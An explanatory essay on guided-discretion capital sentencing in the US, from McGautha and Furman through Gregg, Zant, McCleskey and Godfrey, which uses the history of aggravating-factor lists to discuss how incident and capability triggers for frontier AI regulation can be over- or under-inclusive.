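# Lists of aggravating factors after Gregg v. Georgia as a model for AI risk triggers, and where fixed lists fail

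## Listed factors, discretion and the two ways a list can err

In American law, an aggravating factor is a circumstance, listed in a statute, that makes a murder punishable by death or by the highest grade of penalty. Examples include killing for money and killing more than one person. Since 1976, in most states that keep the death penalty, a jury can impose death only if it finds at least one listed factor, and even then it does not have to. Lawyers call this guided discretion.

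People who write rules for artificial intelligence face a similar drafting problem. They must state in advance which incidents a company has to report and which models need escalated review, meaning closer scrutiny than usual by the company, an outside evaluator or a government. They can draw on fifty years of experience with capital statutes, much of it discouraging.

### Sentencing without a list

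Until 1972, American juries in capital cases typically chose between death and prison with no standards to guide them. *McGautha v. California*, for example, began when two men, McGautha and Wilkinson, held up a shop in 1967 and one of them shot a man dead. Each blamed the other. The judge told the jurors to follow their own "judgment, conscience, and absolute discretion", and they chose death for McGautha and life in prison for Wilkinson. McGautha argued that a choice with no governing rule was lawless. In 1971 the U.S. Supreme Court rejected his argument in an opinion by Justice John M. Harlan.

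Harlan's argument was mostly historical. In 1794 Pennsylvania's legislators tried to reserve death for first-degree murder, which included all "willful, deliberate and premeditated" killings. Within a year the distinction between the degrees had practically vanished. Jurors sometimes refused to convict when a killing fitted the definition but they did not think it deserved death. Legislators eventually stopped refining the definition and let juries choose the sentence, beginning with Tennessee in the 1830s. A British Royal Commission studied the same problem between 1949 and 1953 and decided that no formula could sort murders by gravity. Harlan concluded that identifying beforehand the features of killings and killers that call for death, and putting those features into words that a jury could fairly apply, were both "beyond present human ability". He thought a court that tried might even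 do harm by narrowing what jurors considered, since "no list of circumstances would ever be really complete".

A drafter can fail by not knowing what the bad cases will look like, or by knowing well enough but finding no wording that covers those cases and excludes the others.

A year later, in *Furman v. Georgia* (1972), the same Court stopped the death penalty anyway. The justices split five to four and wrote nine separate opinions. Wang (2015) notes in *Deserving of Life* that lawyers treat those of Justices Potter Stewart and Byron White as controlling, because they had switched sides since McGautha's case. Stewart compared the death sentences before him to being struck by lightning. Many other people convicted of rape and murder in 1967 and 1968 were just as blameworthy, he wrote, and these defendants were "a capriciously selected random handful". He added that if there was any discernible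 basis for the selection, it was race, but he put that point aside as unproven. White, after ten years of reading such cases almost daily, could find "no meaningful basis" for distinguishing the few that ended in a death sentence from the many that did not.

Justice William Brennan noted that American courts imposed an average of 106 death sentences a year between 1961 and 1970, and that there were 135 executions in the whole decade, against thousands of murders and rapes every year in states that allowed the death penalty. The states replied that juries were picking out the extreme cases. Brennan wrote that if Furman's crime was extreme, so was nearly every murder. Furman was burgling a house at night when the owner surprised him, and as he fled he fired one shot through a closed door and killed the man. He said that he had tripped over a wire and the gun had gone off. The jurors knew his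 race, his age and where he worked, and they took an hour and 35 minutes to convict him and sentence him to death.

The decision effectively voided every state's death-penalty law and spared more than 600 people on death row, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Arbitrariness*. But it did not refute Harlan. The majority argued that juries without guidance choose more or less at random, which could be true even if nobody can write a good list. Legislators who wanted to restore the death penalty had to act as though Harlan was wrong.

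### The list in the Model Penal Code

In 1962 the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, practising lawyers and professors, recommended a Model Penal Code for states to adopt. Section 210.6 set out when a court might impose death. According to a later report by the Institute's governing Council (American Law Institute, 2009), the Code's chief drafters and most of their advisers wanted no death penalty in it. The Institute declined to take a side and offered what one drafter called "the most reasonable standards and procedures" for states that kept the penalty. Legislators ignored the section for ten years, but after *Furman* many of them used it as a template.

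Section 210.6 has eight aggravating factors, and seven of them are fairly concrete:

- the killer was serving a prison sentence;
- the killer had an earlier conviction for murder or a violent felony;
- the killer committed another murder at the same time;
- the killer knowingly created a great risk of death to many people;
- the killing came during, or in flight from, a robbery, rape, arson, burglary or kidnapping;
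- the killer meant to avoid arrest or escape custody;
- the killer did it for money.

The eighth factor covered any murder that was "especially heinous, atrocious or cruel" and showed exceptional depravity. This is a catch-all factor, a broadly worded item meant to cover serious cases that the specific items do not name. Jurors had to find at least one of the eight factors before they could choose a death sentence. They then had to consider a second list of mitigating circumstances, such as youth or duress, and "any other facts" they thought relevant.

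Harlan printed this list as an appendix to his opinion, but he wrote that such criteria gave only the most minimal control over a jury, and he quoted the open-ended wording that let jurors consider other facts. He said little about the requirement that a jury find at least one listed factor before it could impose death, and legislators later built their statutes around that requirement.

The list can count a killing that may have been accidental among the worst murders and leave out a planned one, as two cases that came before the Court show. Furman's easily qualifies, because he shot a man while fleeing a burglary. Crampton, whose appeal the Court decided together with McGautha's, had threatened to kill his wife. According to the prosecution, he then stole guns, went to her home and shot her in the face at close range. None of the seven concrete factors plainly fits his case unless his criminal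 record included a violent felony, though the catch-all might.

Some legislatures tried to end random sentencing by making the death penalty automatic for certain crimes. The Court struck those laws down in 1976 because, as the Death Penalty Information Center explains, they left no room for differences between defendants. That same year, it upheld guided discretion in *Gregg v. Georgia* and companion cases. Georgia's 1973 statute listed aggravating factors but, as Thaxton (2016) notes, no mitigating ones.

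The Institute's members eventually withdrew its section in May 2009, as Steiker (2010) described in *Jordan Steiker Testimony Regarding American Law Institute's Withdrawal of Capital Punishment*. The Council's report that year said that it was difficult to keep lists from covering a large percentage of murderers, and that naming the worst murders in advance was in tension with judging each defendant individually. The Council was also worried about racial disparities, inadequate defence lawyers, wrongful convictions and elected judges. Better drafting would not have fixed those problems, so the vote should not be read as a judgment on lists alone.

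### Two stages and two kinds of error

Suppose a school wants children who are too ill for class to go home, and lets its nurse send a child home only for a fever, vomiting or a rash. In the eligibility stage, the nurse checks whether the child has at least one of these listed factors. If so, the nurse decides in the selection stage whether this particular child should go home, all things considered. A capital jury in Georgia works the same way. Even after the prosecution has proved an aggravating factor, jurors can spare the defendant because of, say, childhood abuse, according to the New Georgia Encyclopedia's *Gregg v. Georgia*.

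Suppose a boy is drowsy and confused after a knock on the head. The nurse cannot send him home, because nobody thought to list head injuries. This is under-inclusion, the failure of a list to cover a case that its purpose would cover. A girl with a nettle rash meets the list even though she is well. This is over-inclusion, the failure of a list to leave out a case that its purpose would leave out. The school could add a catch-all, "or seems seriously unwell", which would cover the boy but might also let in many children who are pretending to be ill to avoid a maths test. If the school added runny noses, nearly every child would qualify by February. The list would then fail at narrowing, the requirement that it single out a real subset of cases and not nearly all of them.

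Discretion used after a case has met the list's criteria can correct only over-inclusion. The nurse can send the girl back to class at the selection stage, but she can't help the boy there because his case never reaches that stage.

### Rules and standards

The nurse's list is what lawyers call a rule, because someone decided its content in advance. "Send home any child too ill for class" would be a standard, which gets its content when someone applies it. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, compared their costs. Rules typically cost more to create, while standards tend to cost more to use, both for people working out what they may do and for an adjudicator who later judges what they did. People are also more likely to follow a rule when they can find out cheaply how it applies to them.

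Suppose a rule costs *R* to write and *a* each time someone applies it, and a standard costs *S* to write and *b* each time, with *R* greater than *S* and *b* greater than *a*. The rule costs less overall once people have applied it more than (*R* − *S*)/(*b* − *a*) times. Rules therefore suit situations that recur often in much the same form. This calculation leaves out the harm from wrong decisions, which may outweigh the other costs in a rare and novel disaster.

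Kaplow also distinguished when a law's content is decided from how detailed the law is. A legislature can write a crude rule or a detailed one, and a crude rule will usually cover too many cases or too few. When a list has this problem, the remedy may be a more detailed list rather than more discretion. Guided discretion combines a rule at the eligibility stage with something close to a pure standard at the selection stage.

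### Triggers for frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most advanced AI models at a given time. In rules about these models, a trigger is a stated condition that, once met, requires a step such as reporting, review or a halt. Some rule-writers set tiers of scrutiny, each with its own trigger and consequences.

An incident criterion is a trigger based on something that has happened, and the European Union's AI Act contains one. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* quotes the Act's definition, under which an incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or certain other harms. California's SB 53 also relies on a list of events, requiring frontier developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident".

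A capability criterion looks at what a model is able to do, whether or not harm has occurred. Three frontier companies had published policies with such triggers when *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) appeared, and *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes them as the most common approach in the companies' safety frameworks. They let a reviewer step in before anyone gets hurt, and evaluators can measure capability more easily than risk. But capability is only a proxy for risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* acknowledges that danger also depends on how many malicious people want to use a model, how able they are, and how well society has prepared. A capability criterion can therefore err both ways, by catching a powerful model that nobody misuses or missing a weaker one that is used against a badly prepared target.

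Harlan's concern about wording also applies to AI risk thresholds. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* recommends making thresholds specific enough that several evaluators with the same resources would reach the same answer about a model. Evaluators would have trouble agreeing on when a phrase like "especially heinous" applies.

Some lawmakers have relied on a cruder proxy, the amount of computation used to train a model. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026) describes a bill with both a compute threshold and a cost threshold. The two thresholds may have covered the same models at first, but the cost of training was projected to fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million by 2029. By early 2025 Anthropic had trained Claude 3.7 with just under 10<sup>26</sup> operations for a few tens of millions of dollars. A developer could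 soon train a model of the size the drafters had in mind and spend too little to come under the bill, which would make the list under-inclusive with no change to its text. LawAI, a legal research group, recommends compute thresholds as an initial filter, with capability evaluations as a complement, which resembles a simple eligibility stage followed by closer review.

Searches found no source that applies capital sentencing to AI triggers. The closest, *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, takes its legal history from the regulation of boilers and meat. The comparison is this reference's own, and it is weak in at least two ways. Aggravating factors concern what a defendant has done, so they resemble incident criteria far more than capability criteria; section 210.6 has no entry for what a person might be able to do. The consequences of error also differ. A murderer whom the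 list misses still goes to prison, which people who want to keep executions rare can accept. When a list misses an AI incident, there may be no review at all, and the same failure can recur at another company. That is a reason to make AI triggers broader than capital ones, at least where they impose only a light duty. A needless report takes some staff time, while a needless halt could be very expensive.

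## Georgia's 1973 statute and the case of Troy Gregg

Georgia's legislators took up a new death-penalty law first when they met in January 1973, about six months after *Furman*. Some wanted to defy the Court and re-enact the old law, as Thaxton (2016) recounts in *Un-Gregg-ulated*, and others proposed making death sentences automatic, but neither group succeeded. The bill that passed, by 154 votes to 16 in the House and 47 to 7 in the Senate, took most of its list of aggravating factors from the Model Penal Code. Opponents called it a cosmetic change that would do little for poor and black defendants. Governor Jimmy Carter signed it in March. The law allowed death sentences for some robberies and rapes in which nobody had died, although Carter, while running for president three years later, described it as limited to "a few aggravated crimes", such as murder by a prisoner already serving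 life.

### From conviction to review

The statute kept the death penalty for six crimes: murder, armed robbery, rape, treason, aircraft hijacking, and kidnapping for ransom or with harm to the victim. A jury first decided only whether the defendant was guilty. If it convicted, the same jurors attended a separate penalty hearing, where they could learn things that might have prejudiced them earlier, such as the defendant's criminal record. Prosecutors could use only aggravating evidence they had disclosed before the trial.

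The jurors then had to decide whether the prosecution had proved at least one aggravating factor beyond a reasonable doubt. (Treason and hijacking needed none.) The plurality opinion in *Gregg* reprints the ten factors, which in shortened form are:

1. the offender had an earlier conviction for a capital felony, or a "substantial history" of serious assaults;
2. the crime took place during another capital felony, an aggravated battery, a burglary or an arson;
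3. the offender knowingly put several people's lives in serious danger in a public place;
4. the offender killed for money or something else of value;
5. the victim was a current or former judge or prosecutor, killed during or because of official duties;
6. the offender hired or directed someone else to kill, or killed on another person's behalf;
7. the crime was "outrageously or wantonly vile, horrible or inhuman", the catch-all factor;
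8. the victim was a police officer, prison employee or firefighter on duty;
9. the offender was in custody or had escaped from it;
10. the offender killed to avoid or prevent an arrest or detention.

Georgia's main additions to the Model Penal Code's list protect people in certain jobs and cover those who hire a killer.

If the jurors found no aggravating factor, a murderer went to prison for life. If they found at least one, they moved to the selection stage and could consider anything else about the crime or the defendant, for or against. They could spare a defendant without finding any mitigating circumstance, and the judge had to follow their decision. If they chose death, the foreman had to sign a written statement of the factors they had found.

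Every death sentence then went automatically to the Supreme Court of Georgia. The court had to decide whether the sentence resulted from passion, prejudice or some other arbitrary influence, whether the evidence supported the listed factor, and whether the sentence was excessive compared with those in similar cases (proportionality review). To help with that comparison, the trial judge filled in a questionnaire of six and a half pages, with questions on matters including the quality of the defence and whether race had played a role. If the court upheld a sentence, it had to name the similar cases it had considered.

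Like the jury's discretion before it, this review could only take people off the path to execution, so it was no remedy for under-inclusion.

### The killings of Fred Simmons and Bob Moore

In November 1973 Simmons and Moore picked up two hitchhikers, Troy Gregg and Floyd Allen, who were heading north through Florida. Their car broke down, and Simmons bought another with some of the cash he was carrying. A third hitchhiker, Dennis Weaver, rode with them as far as Atlanta. Late that night the four remaining men stopped beside the highway to rest, and the next morning Simmons and Moore were lying dead in a ditch. Weaver read about the shootings in a newspaper and described the car to the police, who found Gregg and Allen in it in North Carolina. Gregg had the murder weapon in his pocket.

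Gregg said he had fired in self-defence. Allen told a different story, which a detective repeated to the jury. In Allen's version, Gregg announced that he was going to rob the two men, braced himself against the car to improve his aim, shot them as they came up an embankment, and then shot each of them in the head at close range. The jurors convicted Gregg of two murders and two armed robberies.

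Neither side offered further evidence at the penalty hearing. The judge asked the jury to consider three aggravating factors: that Gregg had killed while committing two other capital felonies, the robberies; that he had killed to get money and the car; and that the murders were outrageously vile. The jurors found the first two but not the third, and chose the death penalty on all four counts.

The two factors the jury found describe much the same thing: Gregg killed in order to rob. Grading murders by the number of factors would have counted that feature of the crime twice. Georgia's law avoided this problem, at least formally, because one factor was enough to make a defendant eligible for a death sentence and a second had no further legal effect.

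The Supreme Court of Georgia upheld Gregg's death sentences for murder but set aside the two for robbery. Georgia juries had rarely chosen death for armed robbery, so these sentences failed the comparison with similar cases. The jurors' reasoning was also circular, because they had used the robberies to aggravate the murders and the murders to aggravate the robberies. The court went on to set aside the death sentence in every other armed robbery case that reached it before 1976. It did the same for Jesse Coley, a rapist and the first person sentenced to death under the new law. The comparison with similar cases stopped these sentences after the list of aggravating factors had failed to. Gregg and at least two of the other robbers still had death sentences for murder.

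### Why automatic death sentences fell on the same day

On 2 July 1976 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld Gregg's sentence by seven votes to two, and also approved the guided-discretion laws of Florida and Texas. No single opinion in Gregg's case had a majority. Justice Stewart, who four years earlier had compared death sentences to lightning, announced the result for himself and Justices Lewis Powell and John Paul Stevens.

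They read *Furman* as requiring states to direct and limit a jury's discretion so as to minimise the risk of arbitrary sentences. Harlan had claimed that nobody could write suitable standards. They replied that the drafters of the Model Penal Code had done so, though they conceded that such standards were "by necessity somewhat general". They were persuaded by the combination of a separate hearing that gave jurors the information they needed, a list that directed jurors' attention, and a written finding that an appeal court could check.

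Gregg's lawyers argued that arbitrary choices would still occur at other stages of a case. Prosecutors could decide whom to charge with a capital crime and whom to offer a plea bargain, juries could convict of a lesser offence, and the state could commute a sentence. The three justices answered that each of these decisions could only remove a defendant from consideration for the death penalty, and that the Constitution did not forbid mercy. That answers a defendant who says that the state wronged him by sparing others. But the complaint in *Furman* was that nothing distinguished those who died from those who lived, and the answer is weaker there because erratic mercy can produce that pattern as easily as erratic severity can.

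The U.S. Supreme Court's *Gregg v. Georgia Slip Opinion* (1976) summarises a further answer from Justice White. He would not assume that prosecutors chose on any basis other than the strength of the evidence and the likelihood that a jury would impose death. If they chose on those grounds, their choices would follow the same standards as the jury's. Researchers later collected data to examine this prediction about prosecutors' behaviour.

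The lawyers also argued that the factors were too vague. In response, the three justices looked at how Georgia's judges had applied them. Those judges had upheld a finding of "great risk" against a man who stood up in a church and fired into the congregation, but rejected one where the offender simply kidnapped his victim in a parking lot. They had also struck down the phrase "substantial history". A loosely worded factor might therefore be workable if courts kept reading it narrowly, though cases under the catch-all factor would soon test whether they did.

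North Carolina and Louisiana had responded to *Furman* by making the death penalty mandatory for certain murders, and the Court struck down both laws that day in *Woodson v. North Carolina* and *Roberts v. Louisiana*. As Thaxton explains, a state must first limit eligibility for the death penalty to the worst crimes, then select the most culpable of the people who commit them. A mandatory law lacks the second step, selection. Georgia's old law had the opposite defect, because jurors could select freely from everyone convicted of a capital crime.

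Justice Antonin Scalia later objected, in *Walton v. Arizona* (1990), that the Court had built its doctrine on two incompatible principles. *Furman* required states to restrict discretion, while *Woodson* and later cases barred them from restricting a jury's reasons for mercy. Whether these principles conflict depends on the purpose of the list. Unlimited mercy does not undermine a list meant to keep less serious murderers from being executed, because mercy can only reduce the number of executions. But it can undo whatever a list achieves if the aim is to treat similar murderers alike.

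### What a factor does once a jury has found it

A 1983 case showed how little Georgia's list controlled jurors' choice of sentence. Stephens escaped from a county jail, and two days later Roy Asbell interrupted him and an accomplice as they burgled a house. They robbed Asbell, drove him away in his own vehicle and shot him dead. The jurors found that Stephens had escaped from custody, that he had an earlier conviction for a capital felony, and that he had a "substantial history" of serious assaults. In another defendant's case, the Georgia Supreme Court then struck down the last of these factors as too vague. Stephens argued that his sentence should fall with it, since nobody could know whether the jurors would have chosen death without it.

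When the U.S. Supreme Court asked Georgia's judges to explain their law, they described a pyramid containing every homicide, divided by three planes. The first, near the base, separates murders from other killings. The second separates the murders for which a death sentence is possible. A case passes this plane if the jury finds one listed aggravating factor, and finding more makes no difference. The third separates the cases in which the defendant receives a death sentence. The jurors decide where this plane lies and have "absolute discretion" to leave any case below it.

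On this account, losing one factor did not matter, because the other two had already made Stephens eligible for the death penalty. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted this reasoning in *Zant v. Stephens* (1983). In Georgia, a factor makes a defendant eligible for a death sentence, but jurors need not give it special weight when they choose the sentence. Some other states told jurors to weigh aggravating against mitigating circumstances, and courts in Arkansas, North Carolina, Tennessee and Wyoming had set aside death sentences when one of the aggravating factors proved invalid.

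The Court did require each factor to "genuinely narrow" the class of people eligible for death and to reasonably justify treating them more severely than other murderers. This requirement gives the idea of narrowing its legal force. But *Zant* is hard to reconcile with the language of 1976, when the three justices quoted with approval a claim that "clear and objective standards" controlled Georgia's juries. After *Zant*, those standards determined only who was eligible for death. The remaining protections against arbitrary sentences were a list narrow enough to make few people eligible and a state court willing to compare cases afterwards.

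### Did sentences become less arbitrary?

One way to test a new list is to apply it to old cases. Furman's burglary meets Georgia's second factor, just as it meets the Model Penal Code's list, so he could have received the same sentence under the law his case produced. According to Thaxton, Georgia had 43 people on death row when the Court decided *Furman*: 29 for murder, 12 for rape and two for armed robbery. Rapists and robbers could still qualify under the new list if they had, for instance, an earlier capital conviction. Death sentences for those crimes largely ended because of the state court's comparisons and then *Coker v. Georgia*, a 1977 ruling that death was a grossly excessive punishment for raping an adult.

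The most thorough evidence comes from two overlapping projects by the law professors David Baldus and Charles Pulaski and the statistician George Woodworth. For *Procedural Reform of Jury Murder Convictions in Georgia, 1970-1978*, they gathered cases from before and after the 1973 reform to see whether it had changed the level of arbitrariness and discrimination. The larger project covered more than 2,400 murder and voluntary manslaughter cases, according to an abstract from NCJRS, the U.S. Justice Department's reference service.

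Measuring arbitrariness requires a definition. In *Comparative Review of Death Sentences*, Baldus, Pulaski and Woodworth (1983) called a death sentence comparatively excessive if similar defendants who had committed similar crimes in the same state generally received a lesser sentence. By this definition, a death sentence can be excessive even for a type of murder that could justify execution in principle, if nearly everyone else who committed a similar murder went to prison.

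By this measure, Georgia's new system was somewhat consistent. *Monitoring and Evaluating Contemporary Death Sentencing Systems* (Baldus, Woodworth and Pulaski, 1985) compared its results with those of the researcher Arnold Barnett, who had classified the cases more intuitively. Both analyses found that over half of the death sentences were not excessive. That is better than a lottery would do, but it is a modest result for a procedure meant to make death sentences consistent. It also doesn't show that the list produced the consistency, since jurors may agree about the very worst murders without one.

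### McCleskey and the race of the victim

In 1978, Warren McCleskey, a black man, took part in the armed robbery of a furniture shop, during which someone shot and killed a white police officer. McCleskey denied firing the shot. The jurors convicted him, found two aggravating factors (the robbery and the victim's job as a police officer) and chose the death penalty. His lawyers later used the Baldus research to argue that race had affected sentencing throughout Georgia. The percentages below come from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), and the counts come from the textbook *Inferring and Explaining*.

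| Defendant and victim | Prosecutor sought death | Defendant received death |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Black defendant, white victim | 70% | 22% (50 of 223) |
| White defendant, white victim | 32% | 8% (58 of 748) |
| White defendant, black victim | 19% | 3% (2 of 60) |
| Black defendant, black victim | 15% | 1% (18 of 1,443) |

Most of the black defendants had killed black people, and death sentences for those killings were rare. This is why, without accounting for the victim's race, 4% of black defendants were sentenced to death, compared with 7% of white defendants.

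Raw percentages could mislead if the killings of white victims were worse in other ways. Baldus and his colleagues therefore collected 230 variables that might explain the gap. In a model that adjusted for 39 of them, killers of white victims were, in the Court's phrase, 4.3 times as likely to be sentenced to death as killers of black victims. The defendant's race made little difference in that model, with a ratio of 1.1. In *Whom the State Kills*, Phillips and Marceau more carefully describe the 4.3 figure as an odds ratio. If a killer of a black victim had a 10% chance of a death sentence, multiplying the odds by 4.3 would give a comparable killer of a white victim a chance of about 32%, rather than 43%.

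The disparity was greatest among murders of mid-range severity, where 34.4% of cases with white victims ended in a death sentence, compared with 14.4% of those with black victims. Baldus testified that the effect of race disappeared in the most aggravated cases, where nearly everyone would agree on death, and appeared where the people deciding had a real choice. This fits the account of the law in *Zant*, since once jurors had found an aggravating factor, they had no guidance on how to choose the sentence.

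The federal trial judge thought little of the research. The questionnaires missed some details of the crimes, the researchers often could not tell whether a penalty hearing had taken place, and adding 20 variables to the largest model sharply reduced the statistical significance of race. The judge also objected that this model, with an *r*² between 0.46 and 0.48, failed to predict the outcome in half of the cases. That misreads *r*², which measures how much of the variation in outcomes a model accounts for. Guessing "no death sentence" every time would have been right in about 95% of the cases in the table but explained none of the variation. Still, the model left much of the variation unexplained, which could reflect either arbitrary choices or relevant facts that nobody recorded.

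The Supreme Court assumed that the statistics were valid but ruled against McCleskey, five to four. Powell wrote that a defendant who claims unequal treatment must prove that the people who decided his case acted with a discriminatory purpose. Courts accepted statistics as proof of bias in hiring and in choosing jury pools, where one employer or commission makes many decisions on a few common criteria. But hundreds of juries had decided these cases, each on its own facts, and the state could not call jurors to explain their decisions. Because criminal justice depends on discretion, Powell wanted "exceptionally clear proof" before inferring that it had been abused. The Court also rejected the claim that the system was cruel and unusual. It saw at most a discrepancy that appeared to correlate with race, and suggested that McCleskey take his argument to legislatures.

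McCleskey's own expert had testified that statistics describe an average and cannot show what happened in one case. The Court had asked for proof about a single case, but a defect of this kind is visible only across many cases.

Later appeals did not even out the disparity. Scott Phillips and Justin Marceau followed the same defendants to the end of their cases. According to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Study Finds Staggering Race of Victim Disparities in Georgia Executions*, the state executed 22 of the 972 defendants whose victims were white and two of the 1,503 whose victims were black. The rate was 17 times as high in the first group. The exact ratio is uncertain because the second group had only two executions, but it is hard to doubt that the rate was higher when the victims were white.

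### The prosecutor ahead of the list

White's prediction about prosecutors concerned a decision made before any jury sees the list. Thaxton examined that decision using Georgia records from 1993 to 2000, which cover 1,238 people convicted of murder whose crimes involved at least one listed factor. Prosecutors formally sought the death penalty against 400 of them, and 54 were sentenced to death. The list excluded none of the 1,238, so the reduction to 54 came almost entirely from discretion, mostly that of prosecutors.

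Thaxton compared the state's judicial circuits, each with one district attorney, after adjusting for 35 facts about the crime, defendant and victim. For a typical eligible murder, the chance that the prosecutor would seek death ran from about 12% in the Atlanta circuit to 59% in the Ocmulgee circuit. The model implies 681 capital prosecutions over the period if every prosecutor had behaved like those in the Griffin circuit, near the severe end, and 274 if they had all behaved like those in the Cobb circuit, near the lenient end.

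Thaxton's main statistic, the intraclass correlation, is less convincing. It equals *ψ*/(*ψ* + *θ*), where *ψ* is the unexplained variation between circuits and *θ* the unexplained variation within them. Georgia scored about 0.18, and Thaxton reads anything under 0.4 as very poor reliability. But if all the circuits followed an identical policy, *ψ* would be zero and so would the score. A low value could therefore come from a uniform state or a chaotic one, and the spread between circuits is better evidence.

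Even that spread does not quite refute White, because local juries may differ too, and prosecutors who correctly anticipate them would produce some of the same variation. Those prosecutors would be following the jury's standards, as White expected, but people who committed similar murders in different parts of Georgia would still face very different risks.

A long list also affects people who never face a penalty hearing. Among defendants against whom prosecutors sought death and whose outcome is known, 59% ended their cases with a plea, compared with 39% of eligible defendants against whom prosecutors did not seek death. Thaxton argues that eligibility gives prosecutors leverage, because a defendant may accept life without parole to avoid the risk of execution. The difference in plea rates is consistent with this, though prosecutors may also seek death in cases where the evidence is stronger.

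None of these writers discusses AI, and the comparison is this reference's own. A company deciding whether an odd event in its systems counts as an incident is in roughly the same position as the Georgia prosecutor. It decides before any regulator applies the list, and the regulator may never hear of the events the company sets aside. An auditor checking whether a reporting trigger worked consistently would need a sample of those unreported events, as Thaxton needed the murders for which nobody sought the death penalty.

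### The end of compulsory comparison

If the aggravating factors cover many murders and the jury can then choose freely, proportionality review has to be the main safeguard against arbitrary death sentences. By 1983 more than twenty states had laws requiring some form of this review, according to Baldus and colleagues. The Court had relied on Georgia's version in *Gregg* and again in *Zant*. Yet in January 1984, seven months after *Zant*, it held in *Pulley v. Harris* that the Constitution did not generally require such comparative review. California did not require it, and the justices thought the state's other safeguards were sufficient. Justice White wrote that any system may occasionally produce "aberrational outcomes", and that these were very different from the defects in *Furman*.

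The ruling was only a partial reversal, because the Court had upheld Texas's law in 1976 without this kind of review, and the ruling left open that a system with too few other checks might need it. But as Thaxton points out, White cited no evidence that the old defects were gone. Justice Brennan, dissenting, objected to letting executions proceed on an "unexamined assumption" that the new procedures worked. States could keep comparing cases, and Georgia's statute still required its judges to do so.

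In 1976 nobody had shown the Court any data on how guided discretion performed, and the American Law Institute later called its own model an untested innovation. By the time the Institute withdrew the model in 2009, evidence of how it performed was available. According to Thaxton, the Institute's members were most troubled that arbitrariness, bias and serious legal error had persisted through decades of procedural reform aimed at removing them. Georgia kept its statute, with few changes from the text Carter signed.

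## Georgia's catch-all factor and Godfrey v. Georgia

Georgia's catch-all, the seventh factor on its list, covered murders that were "outrageously or wantonly vile, horrible or inhuman", so long as they involved "torture, depravity of mind, or an aggravated battery to the victim". The adjectives could mean almost anything. Depravity of mind was much vaguer than the other two conditions, which were fairly concrete. Georgia's criminal code, for instance, defined aggravated battery as maliciously depriving someone of a body part, making a body part useless, or seriously disfiguring it.

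In *Gregg*, Justices Stewart, Powell and Stevens admitted that any murder arguably involves depravity or an aggravated battery. They approved the wording anyway, because they saw no reason to assume that Georgia's judges would read it so loosely.

### Two killings in a trailer

In September 1977 Godfrey threatened his wife with a knife, and she left him after 28 years of marriage. She filed for divorce, moved in with her mother and refused to come back. On the evening of 20 September, after two angry phone calls, he carried a shotgun to his mother-in-law's trailer, where the two women were playing cards with his 11-year-old daughter. He shot his wife through the window. He hit his daughter with the gun as she fled, then shot his mother-in-law. Both women died instantly from head wounds. Godfrey called the sheriff, waited outside and told an officer that he had committed a "hideous crime",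 that he had been thinking about it for eight years and that he would do it again.

Godfrey's death sentences rested on the seventh factor alone. The prosecutor told the jurors three times that the case involved no torture or aggravated battery, which left only depravity of mind. The judge read them the factor without explaining any of its terms. They chose death for both murders, and their written finding repeated the factor's adjectives but left out the rest. Georgia's Supreme Court called this phrasing "not objectionable" and upheld the sentences.

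Georgia applied its catch-all factor in Godfrey, though a more specific factor could have covered the case. The earlier Model Penal Code list included committing another murder at the same time, but Georgia's legislators had not made multiple murder a separate factor. Their second factor, murder during another capital felony, might have applied, and Stewart left open whether some other factor could have supported the sentences.

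In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Godfrey v. Georgia* (1980), six of the nine justices voted to set the death sentences aside. Stewart, writing for four of them, said that "a person of ordinary sensibility could fairly characterize almost every murder" in the words that the jury had used. Jurors could not tell from those words which murders to leave out, and nobody could know how this jury had understood them. He also concluded that Godfrey's mind was no more depraved than any other murderer's. The victims had died at once, they were relatives who were causing him extreme distress, and he soon admitted the killings. Stewart gave no weight to the gruesome scene, which resulted from the use of a shotgun instead of a rifle.

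Justice White, dissenting, thought the facts fitted the statute well enough. The mother-in-law had seen her daughter die and had waited while Godfrey reloaded, which White suggested was torture. He also thought Georgia's judges could reasonably see an aggravated battery in the victims' wounds. Chief Justice Warren Burger added that Godfrey's own word for the crime, "hideous", meant much the same as the words in the statute. The wording is a problem because these readings are plausible. If a few moments of terror count as torture and a fatal wound counts as an aggravated battery, the factor excludes very few murders.

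Jurors did sometimes reject the catch-all factor, as Gregg's jury had for his two roadside killings. Godfrey's jury applied it to two instant deaths in a family quarrel. Either finding is defensible alone, but it is hard to think of a rule that would produce both.

### Tying the words to facts

A court can save a vague phrase in a statute from being struck down by ruling that it applies only when a more specific fact is present. Lawyers call this a limiting construction. The statute's text stays the same, but trial judges should explain the narrower meaning to jurors, and appeals judges should check the evidence against it.

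The Georgia Supreme Court had already begun to narrow the seventh factor. In *Harris v. State* (1976) it said it would not let the factor become a "catchall" and would approve death sentences under it only in cases "at the core". In *Blake v. State* (1977) it explained that the relevant depravity was the kind that leads to torture or an aggravated battery. Stewart combined these statements into a test that required the murderer to have seriously abused the victim physically before death. A jury can decide that from medical evidence and testimony, without relying on its own sense of horror. Godfrey's murders clearly did not meet the test, and the Georgia court had upheld his sentences without applying it.

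Stewart treated this as a departure from an otherwise narrow reading. Justice Thurgood Marshall, who voted with him, doubted that Georgia's judges had ever narrowed the factor much. In the four years since *Gregg*, the judges had never overturned a jury's finding under it. They had upheld a finding against a man who killed a child with a shotgun, without torture or battery, and they were willing to find torture wherever a victim felt pain or expected to die. Marshall also cited a 1979 study by the law professor George Dix, which covered appeals in Georgia, Florida and Texas. Dix concluded that practically every murder could fit Georgia's definition.

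White defended the Georgia court by pointing out that it had reviewed about 99 death sentences and reversed 27 of those cases, five for errors at the trial of guilt and 22 for errors in sentencing. Those figures cover all ten factors and every kind of legal mistake, so White's list of the 11 cases that depended on the seventh factor alone is more revealing. Georgia's judges upheld the death sentence in nine of them. They reversed one because an earlier trial had ended in a life sentence, which made death disproportionate. White and Marshall disagreed about the reason for the other reversal, but both described a fault in how the jury was instructed or what it wrote down. The judges did not find the crime insufficiently vile in any of the 11 cases.

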